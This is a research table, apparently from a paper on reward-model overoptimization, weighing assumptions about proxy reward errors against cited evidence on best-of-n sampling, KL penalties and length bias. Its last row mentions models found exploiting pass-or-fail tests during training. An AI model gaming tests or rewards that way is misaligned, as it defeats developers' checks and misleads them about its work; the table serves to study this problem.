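| Errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward | Scores on ordinary chat outputs look light-tailed (Kwa and colleagues) | Reward models often side with wrong users (Fein and colleagues). Best-of-n can fall below a single draw (Gui and colleagues). Errors of pass-or-fail tests cannot be independent of quality |
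| On each prompt, higher scores never mean worse answers on average | Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results well (Malik and colleagues). In 59 of 65 tests, the top-scoring answers were no worse than average (Gui and colleagues) | Accuracy declines on some mathematics problems at large n (Yano and colleagues). Correcting length bias can reverse it within prompts (Lamparth and colleagues) |
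| The proxy is a correct posterior mean of the true reward | Fresh labels narrow the gap between proxy and gold scores (Wolf and colleagues) | Reward models disagree with most people on over half of the pairs that test vagueness or jargon (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| The policy stays close to a reference on which proxy and true reward correlate | Penalties on divergence prevented large losses in several environments (Laidlaw and colleagues). Moderate training against a strong reward model did no visible harm (Lamparth and colleagues) | Researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward (Laidlaw and colleagues). Accuracy fell despite a KL penalty once a length penalty changed the proxy (Lamparth and colleagues) |
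| No error exceeds a known limit | Pass-or-fail rewards have bounded errors by construction | An exploit that passes the tests has the largest possible error, so the limit is too loose to guarantee a gain. Developers keep finding such exploits during training (*Avalon-M1*, *MiMo-V2.6*) |
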